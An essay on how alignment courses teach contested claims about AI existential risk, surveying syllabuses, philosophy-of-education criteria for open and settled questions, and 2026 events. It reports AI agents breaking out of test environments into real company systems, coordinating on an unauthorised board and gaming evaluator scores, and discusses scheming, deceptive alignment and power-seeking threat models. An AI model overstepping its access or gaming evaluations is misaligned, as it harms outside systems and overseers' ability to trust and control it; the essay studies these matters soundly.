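# How alignment courses should teach contested claims about existential risk

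## What do alignment courses teach about catastrophe?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. An alignment course is a university class, reading group or open online course on the subject. Much of the teaching is technical and covers how engineers train a model to follow instructions, why the training sometimes goes wrong, and how to test for hidden faults. Many courses also teach that such faults could lead to disaster for all of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as would happen if people survived but AI systems made every important decision from then on. People in the field often state their P(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction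 within ten years and another may mean any permanent loss of control at any date.

### The argument and the sceptics' reply

The case for catastrophe starts from two ideas about goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on its goals, so a very capable machine need not have good ones. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most goals are easier to achieve if a system has resources and influence and nobody can switch it off. *Threat Model Literature Review*, an online survey of such arguments, applies the second idea to systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans. Developers train such a system by rewarding the behaviour they can see, which may give it objectives they did not intend. A system with the wrong objectives then has a reason to gain power and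 resist correction. If it succeeds on a large enough scale, people permanently lose control of their future. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious.

Sceptics answer that this argument needs several uncertain steps all to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each of four steps has an even chance of holding, given the ones before, the joint chance is about 6 per cent. Sceptics also doubt particular steps. Progress may stall before machines outclass people. A trained system learns from human writing and human feedback, so its goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. Clumsy, small-scale grabs for power would probably come first and give developers time to react. Those who accept the argument reply that a 6 per cent chance of extinction would be appalling, and that a capable system might hide its aims until correction was no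 longer possible. Much of the dispute is about whether the failures that matter would be visible early.

### University classes

Harvard's graduate course on AI safety, CS 2881R, had thirteen sessions in autumn 2025. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who teaches it, also works at OpenAI, and his syllabus, *CS 2881R* (2025), notes the possible conflict of interest. No session had extinction in its title. Two came close to the subject: one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and one on scheming, in which a system feigns agreement with its developers while pursuing other ends. A generous count would add the last session, on possible futures to 2035, which shared its time with student projects.

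The reading list for those sessions leans towards concern. It includes Joe Carlsmith's long report on scheming and several papers on how fast an "intelligence explosion" might go. It also includes a sceptical essay from 2020, Julian Schrittwieser's *The Case Against the Singularity*, but that essay disputes only runaway progress, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe. Beside it, Barak lists a 2025 essay in which Schrittwieser warns readers against underestimating exponential progress. The sceptical essay was not among the four items Barak marked as reading to do before that session. Of the ten guest lecturers named in the syllabus, eight are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Students therefore heard more from people who build these systems than from academics who think the whole worry is misconceived.

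Barak's own framing is more open than the reading list. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which Barak wrote for students deciding whether to apply, has a chart of nine scenarios for the coming decade, including stagnation, utopia, mass unemployment, digital authoritarianism and a catastrophe with up to seven billion deaths. An OpenAI model supplied the figures, which Barak calls illustrative, and the chart assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. But Barak cautions against being confident that progress will be slow. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects rapid change, had given AI less than an 8 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems achieved it that summer. The expectation of a plateau is now one of the weaker sceptical positions a teacher could present as the main one.

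Stanford's CS120, an introductory course, gives even less room to catastrophe. Stanford lists its creator and instructor as Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral researcher who works on the interpretability and robustness of AI systems. The autumn schedule (Stanford, 2025) has eighteen lectures, on subjects such as human preferences, training data, adversarial attacks and mental health, and none has catastrophe or extinction in its title. One is titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The lectures closest to the subject are one on supervising advanced AI and a recorded one, with optional attendance, on whether an intelligent system wants anything. Most of the readings are technical research papers.

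The course does mention existential risk by name in its diversity statement. The instructors observe that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on it, and they ask students to consider how an author's position informs their views. That is fair advice for reading any literature, but it doesn't help students judge whether an author's argument is sound.

Stanford's emphasis is common in universities. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), an AAAI-26 paper from two Tokyo universities, compares nine offerings, six of them outside Japan. The university courses it sampled shared a core: how models work, then safety concepts such as robustness and interpretability, then practice in testing. The Japanese offerings leaned towards ethics and social justice. The paper sorts the courses by level, orientation, form of assessment and amount of technical practice, but it does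 not record how much time each spent on catastrophe, and it calls its scan illustrative. Its ratings of technical practice also need some care, because the text credits all the courses outside Japan with at least partial practice, while the table rates two of them, at Princeton and MIT, "Limited".

The paper is most useful here as an example of what "AI safety" can mean. Tan and colleagues give priority to false or unreliable output, bias, leaks of private data and attacks through malicious prompts. Their seven-week course, which 35 students took in 2024, reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in week six, as one item in a list. They reproduce a 2021 survey of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI in which unemployment accounts for 58 per cent and extinction is not among the nine categories. A student could do well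 in a course of this kind without encountering the argument that AI poses an existential risk, which takes up much of other syllabuses.

A few university classes make disagreement part of the format. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a course on AI safety and alignment, debates about research papers count for 35 per cent of the grade, and a full panel has one presenter, two critics and two proponents. The papers follow the lecture topics, so the debates may not cover extinction. Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) covers a Harvard Law School course on the values, incentives and anxieties behind AI, and the headline at least presents the question as open.

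### Reading groups and open courses

Student societies and charities run most of the courses in which catastrophe is central. Many of these are field-building courses, whose organisers hope some participants will go on to work in AI safety. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week programme. According to its summer outline, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), experienced teaching assistants lead small weekly sections and assign no work between meetings. One week, "Threat Models", is about catastrophe itself. The week before introduces a premise for it, with papers on deception and on models that tamper with their own rewards. The reading list in MAIA's *Week 3* includes a summary of a 2022 piece by Evan Hubinger on deceptive alignment.

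All five core readings in MAIA's *Week 4* support the case for concern. Two explain orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Two come from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety: an overview of catastrophic risks and the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, whose force comes from its signatories. The last, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, is a story of how things might go wrong over the next few years. The seven recommended readings include *The Problem* (2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence threatens human extinction and points to the growing number of scientists raising the alarm.

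Twelve further readings follow, and none of the twenty-four is recognizable as a rebuttal from its title. The closest thing to a finding of lower risk is a 2024 RAND study, listed last among the optional readings. It found that the chatbots of the time gave no measurable help in planning a biological attack, which has no bearing on loss of control.

MAIA's stated aim for the week is milder than the list. Participants should be able to explain the two theses and why they are central to concerns about advanced AI. A participant could do that and still reject the conclusion, but would have to find the counter-arguments elsewhere or hear them from the teaching assistant.

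BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale, offering free online courses and reporting that it has trained 12,000 people. The usual starting point is *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks, in which an AI safety expert leads discussion among about eight participants. BlueDot addresses it to people who already "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". One of its five units, "Pathways to Harm", is about catastrophe. The others cover the race to build AGI, the drivers of progress, strategies and what participants might do next.

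That unit has changed within the year. In the spring, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* included the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* and pieces on bioterrorism and on coups carried out with AI. The spring outline, in *Unit 1*, had no heading for objections. By September, the outline of *AGI Strategy* had a part on loss of control and, near the end of the unit on strategy, a part called "Examining the objections". This is fairer, though participants reach the objections after a full unit on harms and most of another on what to do about them.

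BlueDot's choices also affect courses it has nothing to do with. For its 2025 fellowship, the Toronto group TAISI (2025) used what its organisers call "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, so gaps in BlueDot's reading list can carry over. Other groups write their own curricula with a similar emphasis. The Brown University group BAIST (2025) describes its policy programme as an introduction with a focus on "safety and catastrophic risk prevention".

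Lens Academy, another open programme, goes furthest. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant's account, describes a course built around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The participant praises the programme for making people retrieve, discuss and reflect on what they read. These methods can be good teaching, but the course still relies on Yudkowsky and Soares to frame the debate.

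Some of these courses exist because of concern about catastrophe, while others barely mention it. Their reading lists are imperfect evidence of what students hear, since a facilitator can argue against every item, and a lecturer with a purely technical syllabus can spend half an hour on extinction because somebody asked. But the differences between the courses are too large to be explained this way.

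### September 2026

Until recently, few people outside the field had reason to care about that difference. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long post on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), the post passed 115 million views, and Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. His leaving before then weakens the common suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful the product is.

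Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when others had not. One reason, as Nolan noted, is that people still employed at Anthropic agreed in public. Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team and was writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees were more worried. Earlier events also helped the warning spread. Earlier in the summer, AI models under test had broken into the systems of real companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow automated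 AI development.

Politicians took up the resignation within days. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) included a comment from Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the US Senate in Michigan, that people in technology do not usually resign because their product could end humanity. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, largely because of the resignation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) said the three were already sponsoring the bill, but LaCasse's account, which rests on people with knowledge of the talks, supports only the claim that they were negotiating. On public radio that Sunday, Rascoe (2026), in *Could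 AI kill us all?*, asked a university academic that question.

The episode adds less evidence about extinction than its audience might suggest. It shows that some well-placed researchers sincerely hold the view, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, close to the answers in some expert surveys. It changed a good deal for teachers, because students now arrive having heard the claim, often in its most alarming form, and a lecturer who leaves it out may seem to be dismissing it. The witnesses are also closely connected to the courses, since Hubinger's work is on MIT's reading list and Hubinger's colleagues give guest lectures at Harvard and Stanford.

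A teacher who takes up the question has to choose between directive and nondirective teaching. Directive teaching aims to get students to believe a particular answer, while nondirective teaching presents several answers without aiming for belief in any one of them. MAIA's core readings on catastrophe would suit a directive teacher, and Barak's chart of scenarios would suit a nondirective one. A lecturer who wants students to think of extinction as science fiction is teaching as directively as one who wants them to be alarmed. A teacher can also use both approaches in the same course. For example, they might teach directively that AI models have broken out of test environments, which is a matter of record, and teach nondirectively about whether such incidents make human extinction likely.

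## How do educators decide whether a question is open or settled?

Teachers need a rule for deciding which questions to teach directively and which to teach nondirectively, so that they neither present guesses as knowledge nor stay neutral on settled facts, such as that the Earth is round. Philosophers of education have argued about that rule at least since 1981, when Robert Dearden published the article "Controversial Issues and the Curriculum". They write mostly about schools and take most of their examples from religion, sex and politics. Their usual word for an open question is "controversial".

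Directive teaching aims to persuade students of an answer and nondirective teaching does not, but either can use almost any method. Michael Hand, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham to whose work much of the recent debate responds, gives the example of mathematical proofs in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*. A proven theorem is settled, but pupils can learn a lot by working out the proof together, and the teacher still intends them to end up believing it. A lecture, meanwhile, can be nondirective. In Tes' *Some topics are not open to debate*, Hand explains that a teacher can be firmly committed to an answer but not try to persuade students of it, because the teacher sees that others could rationally reject it.

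### Counting disagreement

The simplest rule is the behavioural criterion, which treats a question as open if a number of people disagree about it. A teacher who follows it does not have to judge who is right, and so is hard to accuse of taking sides.

But people disagree about nearly everything. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a student guide to one of Hand's papers, gives the example that some people deny the Earth is round, though no school should be neutral about it. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) quotes Dearden's examples, which include children arguing about capital cities and spelling. Dearden also feared that pupils taught on this rule would come to think that truth is whatever some group takes it to be.

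Some teaching materials follow the rule anyway, perhaps without their writers noticing. Hand told Tes about an Oxfam booklet, *Teaching Controversial Issues*, whose first topic is bullying, and about an online resource that asked teachers to present opposing views in a balanced way on subjects including racism. Hand did not think the writers wanted teachers to be neutral about either subject. They had probably used "controversial" to mean "likely to upset people", then added advice that only makes sense for open questions.

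The criterion also misses some open questions. Hand observes that some questions are so remote from people's concerns that hardly anyone argues about them, although it would be bizarre to teach one answer as settled. One such question is whether anything lives beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Anders and Shudak conclude that actual dispute is necessary but not sufficient for a question to be open, but Hand's observation suggests that it isn't necessary.

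### The values of the state

Under the political criterion, a moral question is settled if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal basic rights and liberties, imply an answer to it, and open if they do not. Teachers may then tell pupils that racial discrimination is wrong, while most questions about private conduct stay open. Teachers in state schools have some of the state's authority over children who must attend, so supporters of the criterion argue that if the state should not enforce a view about how people live in private, its teachers should not promote one.

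Hand replies that promoting a view is not the same as enforcing it. Directive moral teaching gives advice and information, whereas the distinction between public and private values is meant to limit commands. Healthy eating is a difficult case for the political criterion. *Reading Task* describes this example and adds smoking: the state should not force anyone to eat well or give up cigarettes, but schools are surely right to encourage both. A pupil who has to sit the teacher's exams may not see as sharp a difference between advice and commands as Hand does. Still, few people would want teachers to be neutral about smoking for that reason.

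Anders and Shudak also raise a historical objection to the political criterion. Public morality once condemned divorce, then became divided about it, and now accepts it. By this criterion, the question would have gone from settled to open and back to settled with the opposite answer. This is a problem for a version of the criterion that bases public values on current opinion. It is a weaker objection to the version they attribute to the philosopher John Petrovic, who emphasises the values of a specifically liberal democratic state. Values such as equality and freedom need not change with public opinion, though people who accept both still argue about what they require.

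### What is live in politics

In *The Political Classroom*, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue for lessons in which high school students deliberate about how people should live together. Under their "politically authentic" criterion, a policy issue is open if it has traction in public decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in legislatures. They defend this test on the grounds that students will enter a real and highly partisan political community and need practice with the arguments they will meet there.

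*Engaging controversy in the classroom* (Jordan, 2021), a teacher's summary of the relevant chapter, lists immigration quotas, voter identification and the sale of raw milk as open issues in the United States, and votes for women and the legality of drunk driving as closed ones. Other issues are "in the tip", meaning they are moving from open to settled or back again. Same-sex marriage was moving towards settled when the book came out in 2015. A politician can also reopen a settled question for teachers without offering a new argument. For example, *The paradox of partisanship* (2018) describes how President Trump's challenge to family unification put a long-standing American civic ideal back in dispute.

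Joel Kushner, a teacher in the study, asked students whether American military intelligence should use torture in interrogations. The question was plainly live, since the Bush administration defended the practice, but the policy was also in tension with respect for human dignity. Kushner later realised that his choice of materials had steered the class towards rejecting torture. Hess and McAvoy think this was wrong, because a teacher who presents a question as open and then steers students to an answer is manipulating them. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the question should have been treated as open. If being politically live is enough to make a question open, slavery would have been an open question in an American classroom of the 1850s.

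The causes of climate change are a factual question, but they are disputed in American politics because one party has resisted the scientific conclusions. Hess and McAvoy say teachers should still not present them as open, since that would ask students to take seriously evidence known to be false. They tell teachers to rely on experts. Jordan points out that the same party also attacks the experts, so this advice will not keep a teacher out of trouble. The advice also makes the test a mixed one, in which teachers use evidence to settle factual questions and political debate to judge which policy questions are open.

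### Hand's argument from rationality

Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Hand defended it in his 2008 article "What Should We Teach as Controversial?", to which most later writers respond. A question can be open even if one answer is better supported, provided a reasonable person could hold the weaker one. Tes summarised Hand's view as requiring the two sides to be equally strong, but the criterion does not require this.

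Hand's argument, put together from the 2008 article and other papers, runs as follows.

1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Rational people accept a claim if the evidence and arguments for it are good enough, and not otherwise.
3. Teachers should therefore show students the evidence, help them to assess it, and encourage them to accept a claim only when the evidence is adequate.
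4. On some questions the evidence leaves only one reasonable answer. A teacher who stays neutral on these because people disagree implies that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief".
5. On other questions the evidence leaves more than one reasonable answer. A teacher cannot reliably bring a class to believe one of them by evidence alone, and would have to add pressure or manipulation.
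6. So teachers should teach a question directively when only one answer is reasonable, and nondirectively when more than one is.

In moral education, Hand sorts moral claims into three kinds. He considers the rules against cheating and promise-breaking justified, so teachers should try to persuade pupils of the reasons for them. He considers the arguments about eating meat and about a duty to vote inconclusive, so pupils should learn both sides and form their own views. He considers some traditional prohibitions, such as the one on masturbation, unjustified, so teachers should help pupils see what is wrong with the arguments for them.

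The epistemic criterion can be demanding to apply. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand examined three moral arguments against homosexual acts and found them rationally indefensible. The criterion therefore implies that schools should teach directively that such acts are not wrong. A teacher who relies on the criterion has to assess the arguments in this way or trust somebody else who has. This is its main practical drawback, since the behavioural criterion requires only checking who disagrees, while the epistemic criterion also requires judging which of the disagreeing parties have a case.

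### Does rationality require the rule?

Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith doubt that neutrality on a settled question does the harm that Hand describes. Tillson (2017) sets out their reply in *When to teach for belief* and agrees with it. A teacher who gives a class a maths problem and withholds the answer does not make anyone think that there is no answer, or that reason is unimportant. Students understand that the teacher wants them to find the answer. Whether neutrality makes students relativists depends on what they infer from it, and Hand's argument contains no observations of students. Hand had found a similar gap in Dearden's case, which did not establish that the behavioural criterion would cause relativism.

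Hand gives a better reason in the later paper on moral inquiry. Presenting a well-justified moral standard as a subject of reasonable disagreement misrepresents it, which Hand calls "tantamount to deception". This holds whatever students go on to infer. It also explains why the maths teacher has done nothing wrong, because withholding an answer for a while is different from telling the class that mathematicians disagree about it.

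Tillson, a philosopher of education at Liverpool Hope University, objects to the other half of the argument. Hand says that the evidence for many religious claims is strong enough to make belief reasonable but not strong enough to make denial unreasonable. Tillson replies that some people must then have reached these beliefs through a fair interpretation of the evidence, and that a teacher could offer students the same interpretation without manipulating those who find it convincing.

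*Moral education and indoctrination* (Hand, 2018), a reply to Tillson and John White on moral teaching, restates the position that when the evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, the teacher cannot demonstrate that one is correct and must persuade in some other way. This is too strong as a claim about every student, for the reason Tillson gives, but more convincing as a claim about whole classes. A fair account of an open question will leave some students unpersuaded, so a teacher determined to have them all believe the same thing will have to use other means to persuade those students. Hand's use of "reliably" in the paper on moral inquiry suggests this more modest reading.

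The underlying dispute is about whether two people with the same evidence can reasonably believe contrary things. Hand's position requires that they can. In the 2023 article *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson sides with the philosophers Roger White and Richard Feldman, who think that when two hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, a reasonable person believes neither. If they are right, students should suspend judgement on an open question rather than pick a side. The teacher still should not push either answer, but could fairly tell a student who had become certain of one that certainty was a mistake.

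### Fairness to religious belief

Trevor Cooling objects to the first step, or at least to how much Hand builds on it. Hand does not accept the authority of scripture as a reason in moral debates, because he considers relying on it unreasonable. In *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), Cooling argues that this shows the epistemic criterion expects too much from decisive reasons and neglects fairness. Many pupils and parents reason about right and wrong from scripture, and a school that rules this out has decided a good deal before the discussion begins. Cooling proposes a "diversity criterion" instead. Hand criticised the proposal, and in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) Cooling answered that Hand had misunderstood its intention.

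Hand is less hostile to religion than the charge may suggest. He accepts that reasonable people disagree about the truth of many religious claims, so the epistemic criterion forbids teachers to promote either atheism or Christianity. But he denies that an appeal to scripture is enough to make a moral question open. Any rule that gives fairness more weight needs a stated limit, because racists can be sincere too, and some of them quote scripture. Without a limit, a diversity criterion would become the behavioural criterion again. Cooling's argument is stronger on how teachers treat religious pupils. A teacher can hold that a moral question is settled and still explain a religious pupil's reasoning accurately and respectfully.

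Hand returned to the criterion in *Revisited* (2025), an essay for the 75th anniversary issue of *Educational Theory*, which appeared in February 2026. It surveys the objections made since 2008 and focuses on what Hand calls the "value worry", arguing that this objection fails.

### Soft-directive teaching

In *The Controversy Over Controversies*, Warnick and Smith (2014) argue that whether a question is open or settled should not strictly determine how teachers teach it. To become rational, they argue, students need knowledge, skill in criticism, some confidence in their own reasoning, and the humility to doubt it. Sometimes a class will gain more from having to settle an issue unaided, even if experts settled it long ago. At other times it may gain more from watching the teacher defend a view.

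Warnick and Smith call their main proposal soft-directive teaching. The teacher openly endorses a position, gives the reasons for it, and asks students to think hard about why it might be wrong. Hand replies that no third category exists, since a teacher either intends to impart a belief or doesn't. His logic is correct, but he misses that Warnick and Smith are asking for guidance about what to do in the classroom.

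Tillson agrees that intentions are too little to go on. Hand defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention, so two teachers could say the same words and only one of them be teaching directively. Tillson therefore looks at behaviour. A teacher can unintentionally push a class towards a view by nodding, raising a sceptical eyebrow, or habitually challenging only one side. Marking is a clearer sign. Teachers can mark "the sun goes around the earth" as wrong, but not "blue is nicer than pink". If a student would lose marks for a well-argued essay that reaches the other conclusion, the teaching is directive, however the syllabus describes it.

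Tillson objects that soft-directive teaching can give students the same confidence in claims that are not equally well supported. Palaeontologists know that dinosaurs existed, but on Tillson's account experts may still reasonably dispute what caused their extinction. A teacher who endorses a claim about each in the same open-minded tone hides this difference. Tillson wants firmer teaching on settled questions but accepts the soft-directive method for some open ones, if the teacher clearly separates the two and does not use the course to campaign.

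### Momentous propositions

Although Tillson rejects both halves of Hand's argument, he keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions. A proposition is momentous if being wrong about it, or having no view on it, is likely to make a large difference to somebody's life. The standard example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. Tillson imagines a world in which only doctors know this. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer, asks why nobody warned him, and is told that he never asked. The doctors have plainly done wrong, and teachers who leave pupils to make up their own minds about smoking would be doing a similar wrong.

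The duty to spread the word applies only to what people know. A teacher who presents a claim as true when it is not known to be true makes students overconfident and closes off alternatives that may be right. High stakes are therefore a reason to include a topic, but they do not by themselves justify directive teaching. Tillson makes this distinction explicit in the 2023 article, where one criterion selects topics on which being wrong would be harmful and another governs how strongly students should believe claims about them. People who think that AI threatens human extinction could reasonably use the first criterion to argue for including the subject in a course, but they would need evidence to teach their conclusion directively, since the size of the disaster would not be enough.

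Tillson relies on the consensus of relevant experts to determine what is known, because most teachers have their knowledge at second hand. Anders and Shudak treat a similar test as decisive. Under their "theoretic" criterion, a question is open if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. This is easier to apply than Hand's rule, but experts can be slow to agree. Tillson grants that Darwin may have known that evolution by natural selection was true while other naturalists were still divided, but would still have teachers wait for consensus. That seems right for most teachers, though they will sometimes teach a question as open when a few people already know the answer. The test also requires agreement on who the experts are, which can itself be disputed in a new field.

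The 2023 article also changes the criterion so that schools promote confidence in proportion to the evidence and no longer have to treat each claim as either settled or open. A teacher could teach directively that an asteroid is the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs without teaching that an asteroid killed them. This suits subjects in which experts deal in probabilities, provided they can roughly agree on them.

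Matthew Clayton and David Stevens draw on political philosophy to object that state education must be justifiable to all politically reasonable citizens, meaning people who regard one another as free and equal and want to cooperate on fair terms. Such people can be badly mistaken about facts and values, and on this view the state may have to leave some of their mistakes uncorrected. Tillson answers that people cannot properly choose how to live if they are ignorant of what bears on the choice. This answer works well for smoking but is less conclusive for religion and morals, where the parties disagree about what counts as ignorance.

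### Vaccines and abortion

The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same questions. One is whether vaccines cause autism, a factual question on which Tillson considers expert opinion settled. Another is whether abortion should be legal, which depends heavily on values.

| Criterion | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open | Open |
| Political | No verdict | Depends on whose account of basic rights the teacher accepts |
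| Politically authentic | Settled, through the exception for established facts | Open wherever the law is in political dispute |
| Epistemic | Settled | Open, if both sides have a reasonable case |
| Theoretic | Settled | Open |

The question of whether vaccines cause autism is open on the behavioural criterion, because enough people believe that they do. Public values, such as a commitment to equal rights, have no bearing on it because it is a question about what vaccines do. The claim also has political traction, since it has had supporters in high office in the United States, and Hess and McAvoy would call the question open if they did not make an exception for established facts. On the epistemic and theoretic criteria, it is settled that vaccines do not cause autism. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy*, a book review, describes the same division and says that where experts agree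 but part of the public does not, teachers should tell students what the experts have concluded.

Tillson adds that asking a class whether vaccines cause autism suggests a doubt that experts no longer have. Teachers should raise the claim only to correct it, and only if students already believe it or might come to. In the same lesson, a teacher can still treat as open the question of whether the law should require parents to vaccinate their children, because the settled facts don't resolve the questions of liberty and public health that it involves.

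The political criterion is the first to fail on abortion. Someone who counts control over one's own body among the basic rights will think that public values require legal abortion, while someone who thinks a foetus has a right to life will think that they forbid it. Consulting the constitution does not help much either. When Anders and Shudak wrote in 2016, the US constitution protected abortion. In 2022 the Supreme Court decided that it did not, but the ruling did not change the moral arguments.

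The question is open in the United States by the politically authentic criterion, because abortion is on ballots and before courts there. It would be closed in a country where no serious party wants to change the law. Anders and Shudak count abortion as open on the epistemic criterion too, because people reach contrary positions by reasoned thought, and they cite court decisions over the years as evidence. They are probably right, but court decisions are weak evidence, since judges have also reasoned their way to conclusions that nobody would now defend. The question is open on that criterion because careful philosophers have argued for both answers and nobody has decisively refuted either. A philosopher who thinks such a refutation exists would have to call the question settled, and could do so while accepting every step of Hand's argument.

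Emil Sætra, taking a pragmatic view, concludes that no single criterion fits every context. The two examples give that view some support. A civics teacher preparing students to vote has good reason to choose issues by their place in politics, but a biology teacher does not. The danger is that a teacher can decide which answer to promote and then look for a criterion that permits it. This is harder if the teacher chooses the criterion to suit the purpose of the course and tells students what it is before applying it to any claim. Teachers also still have to judge the factual claims in policy debates by the evidence, whatever criterion they use to select the debates, as Hess and McAvoy accept in the case of climate change.

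## Which claims about AI catastrophe are open, and which are settled?

The case that AI threatens humanity with extinction includes reports of what AI models have done, forecasts of what they will be able to do, conjectures about how they would then behave, and judgements about which risks deserve most attention. These are different kinds of claim, so no single criterion can classify them all as open or settled.

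The table below splits the case into eight claims and shows whether each is open under three criteria. A claim is open under the epistemic criterion if more than one answer is reasonable, under the theoretic criterion if the relevant experts disagree, and under the politically authentic criterion if it is a live political issue, with factual questions left to experts. The other two criteria are little help. The behavioural criterion makes all eight claims open, because somebody disputes each of them. The political criterion can't classify any of them, because equal rights and liberties imply nothing about how AI will behave.

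| Claim | Epistemic | Theoretic | Politically authentic | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems | Settled | Settled | Settled | Developers admitted it, and an outside evaluator investigated |
| Developers cannot yet reliably check what goals a model has | Settled for now | Settled for now | Settled for now | People who do this work say so, though better methods could change it |
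| AI will surpass the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work by 2035 | Open | Open | Open | Progress is fast, but informed forecasts differ by decades |
| Training is likely to leave very capable systems with harmful goals | Open | Open | Open | Present models overstep limits, but nobody has observed the systems in question |
| Such systems could overpower human institutions | Open | Open | Open | It depends on politics and security as much as on AI |
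| The chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is at least 10% | Open | Open | Open | There are no comparable events to count, and estimates run from near 0 to near 100% |
| Preventing such a catastrophe matters more than reducing AI's present harms | Open | No verdict | Open | It depends partly on values, on which no group has expert authority |
| Governments should pause development of the most advanced AI | Open | Open | Open | People who agree about the risk still disagree about costs and enforcement |

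The criteria agree almost everywhere, so a teacher can plan a course without choosing between them. Whether a claim counts as open or settled depends more on its wording. Far fewer people would deny that training *could* leave a system with harmful goals than would deny that it is *likely* to. A teacher who gets a class to agree to "could" and then proceeds as if it had accepted "likely" is teaching a conjecture as settled.

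### What the break-ins establish

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. The instructions given to its models described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they got into real outside systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

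Teachers can teach all this directively, because the companies were admitting to something embarrassing and, in the Hugging Face case, an outside body looked into it. It is harder to judge what the incidents imply about catastrophe. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators would score them. A sceptic can fairly call that cheating on a test, which is very different from seeking power over people. Those who fear catastrophe answer that instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, since the agents used unauthorised access as a means to an ordinary goal.

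The incidents make it more credible that capable systems will overstep their limits when doing so helps with a task. They are much weaker evidence that such systems could keep power against people determined to take it back, because none of the agents tried to keep power.

The claim that developers cannot reliably check a model's goals is settled only for the present, since methods for checking them may improve. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is likewise limited to the present. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, warned that development might accelerate beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

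### How soon, and with what goals?

In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast had been 2060. But the 2023 respondents didn't expect a 50% chance of every occupation being automated until 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Answers to a single question also varied with its wording. Researchers asked for the probability that machines would outperform people by each of several years put the 50% mark 34 years away, while those asked for the year matching each of several probabilities put it 17 years away.

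Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the public expected this in 2037. By November, METR had found that public models could complete much longer tasks, of up to 27 hours, though only about half the time. A teacher can teach as settled that progress has been fast, and faster than many experts predicted. When AI will surpass human experts is still open.

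Opinion is also divided about what goals such systems would have. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median researcher thought less likely than not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

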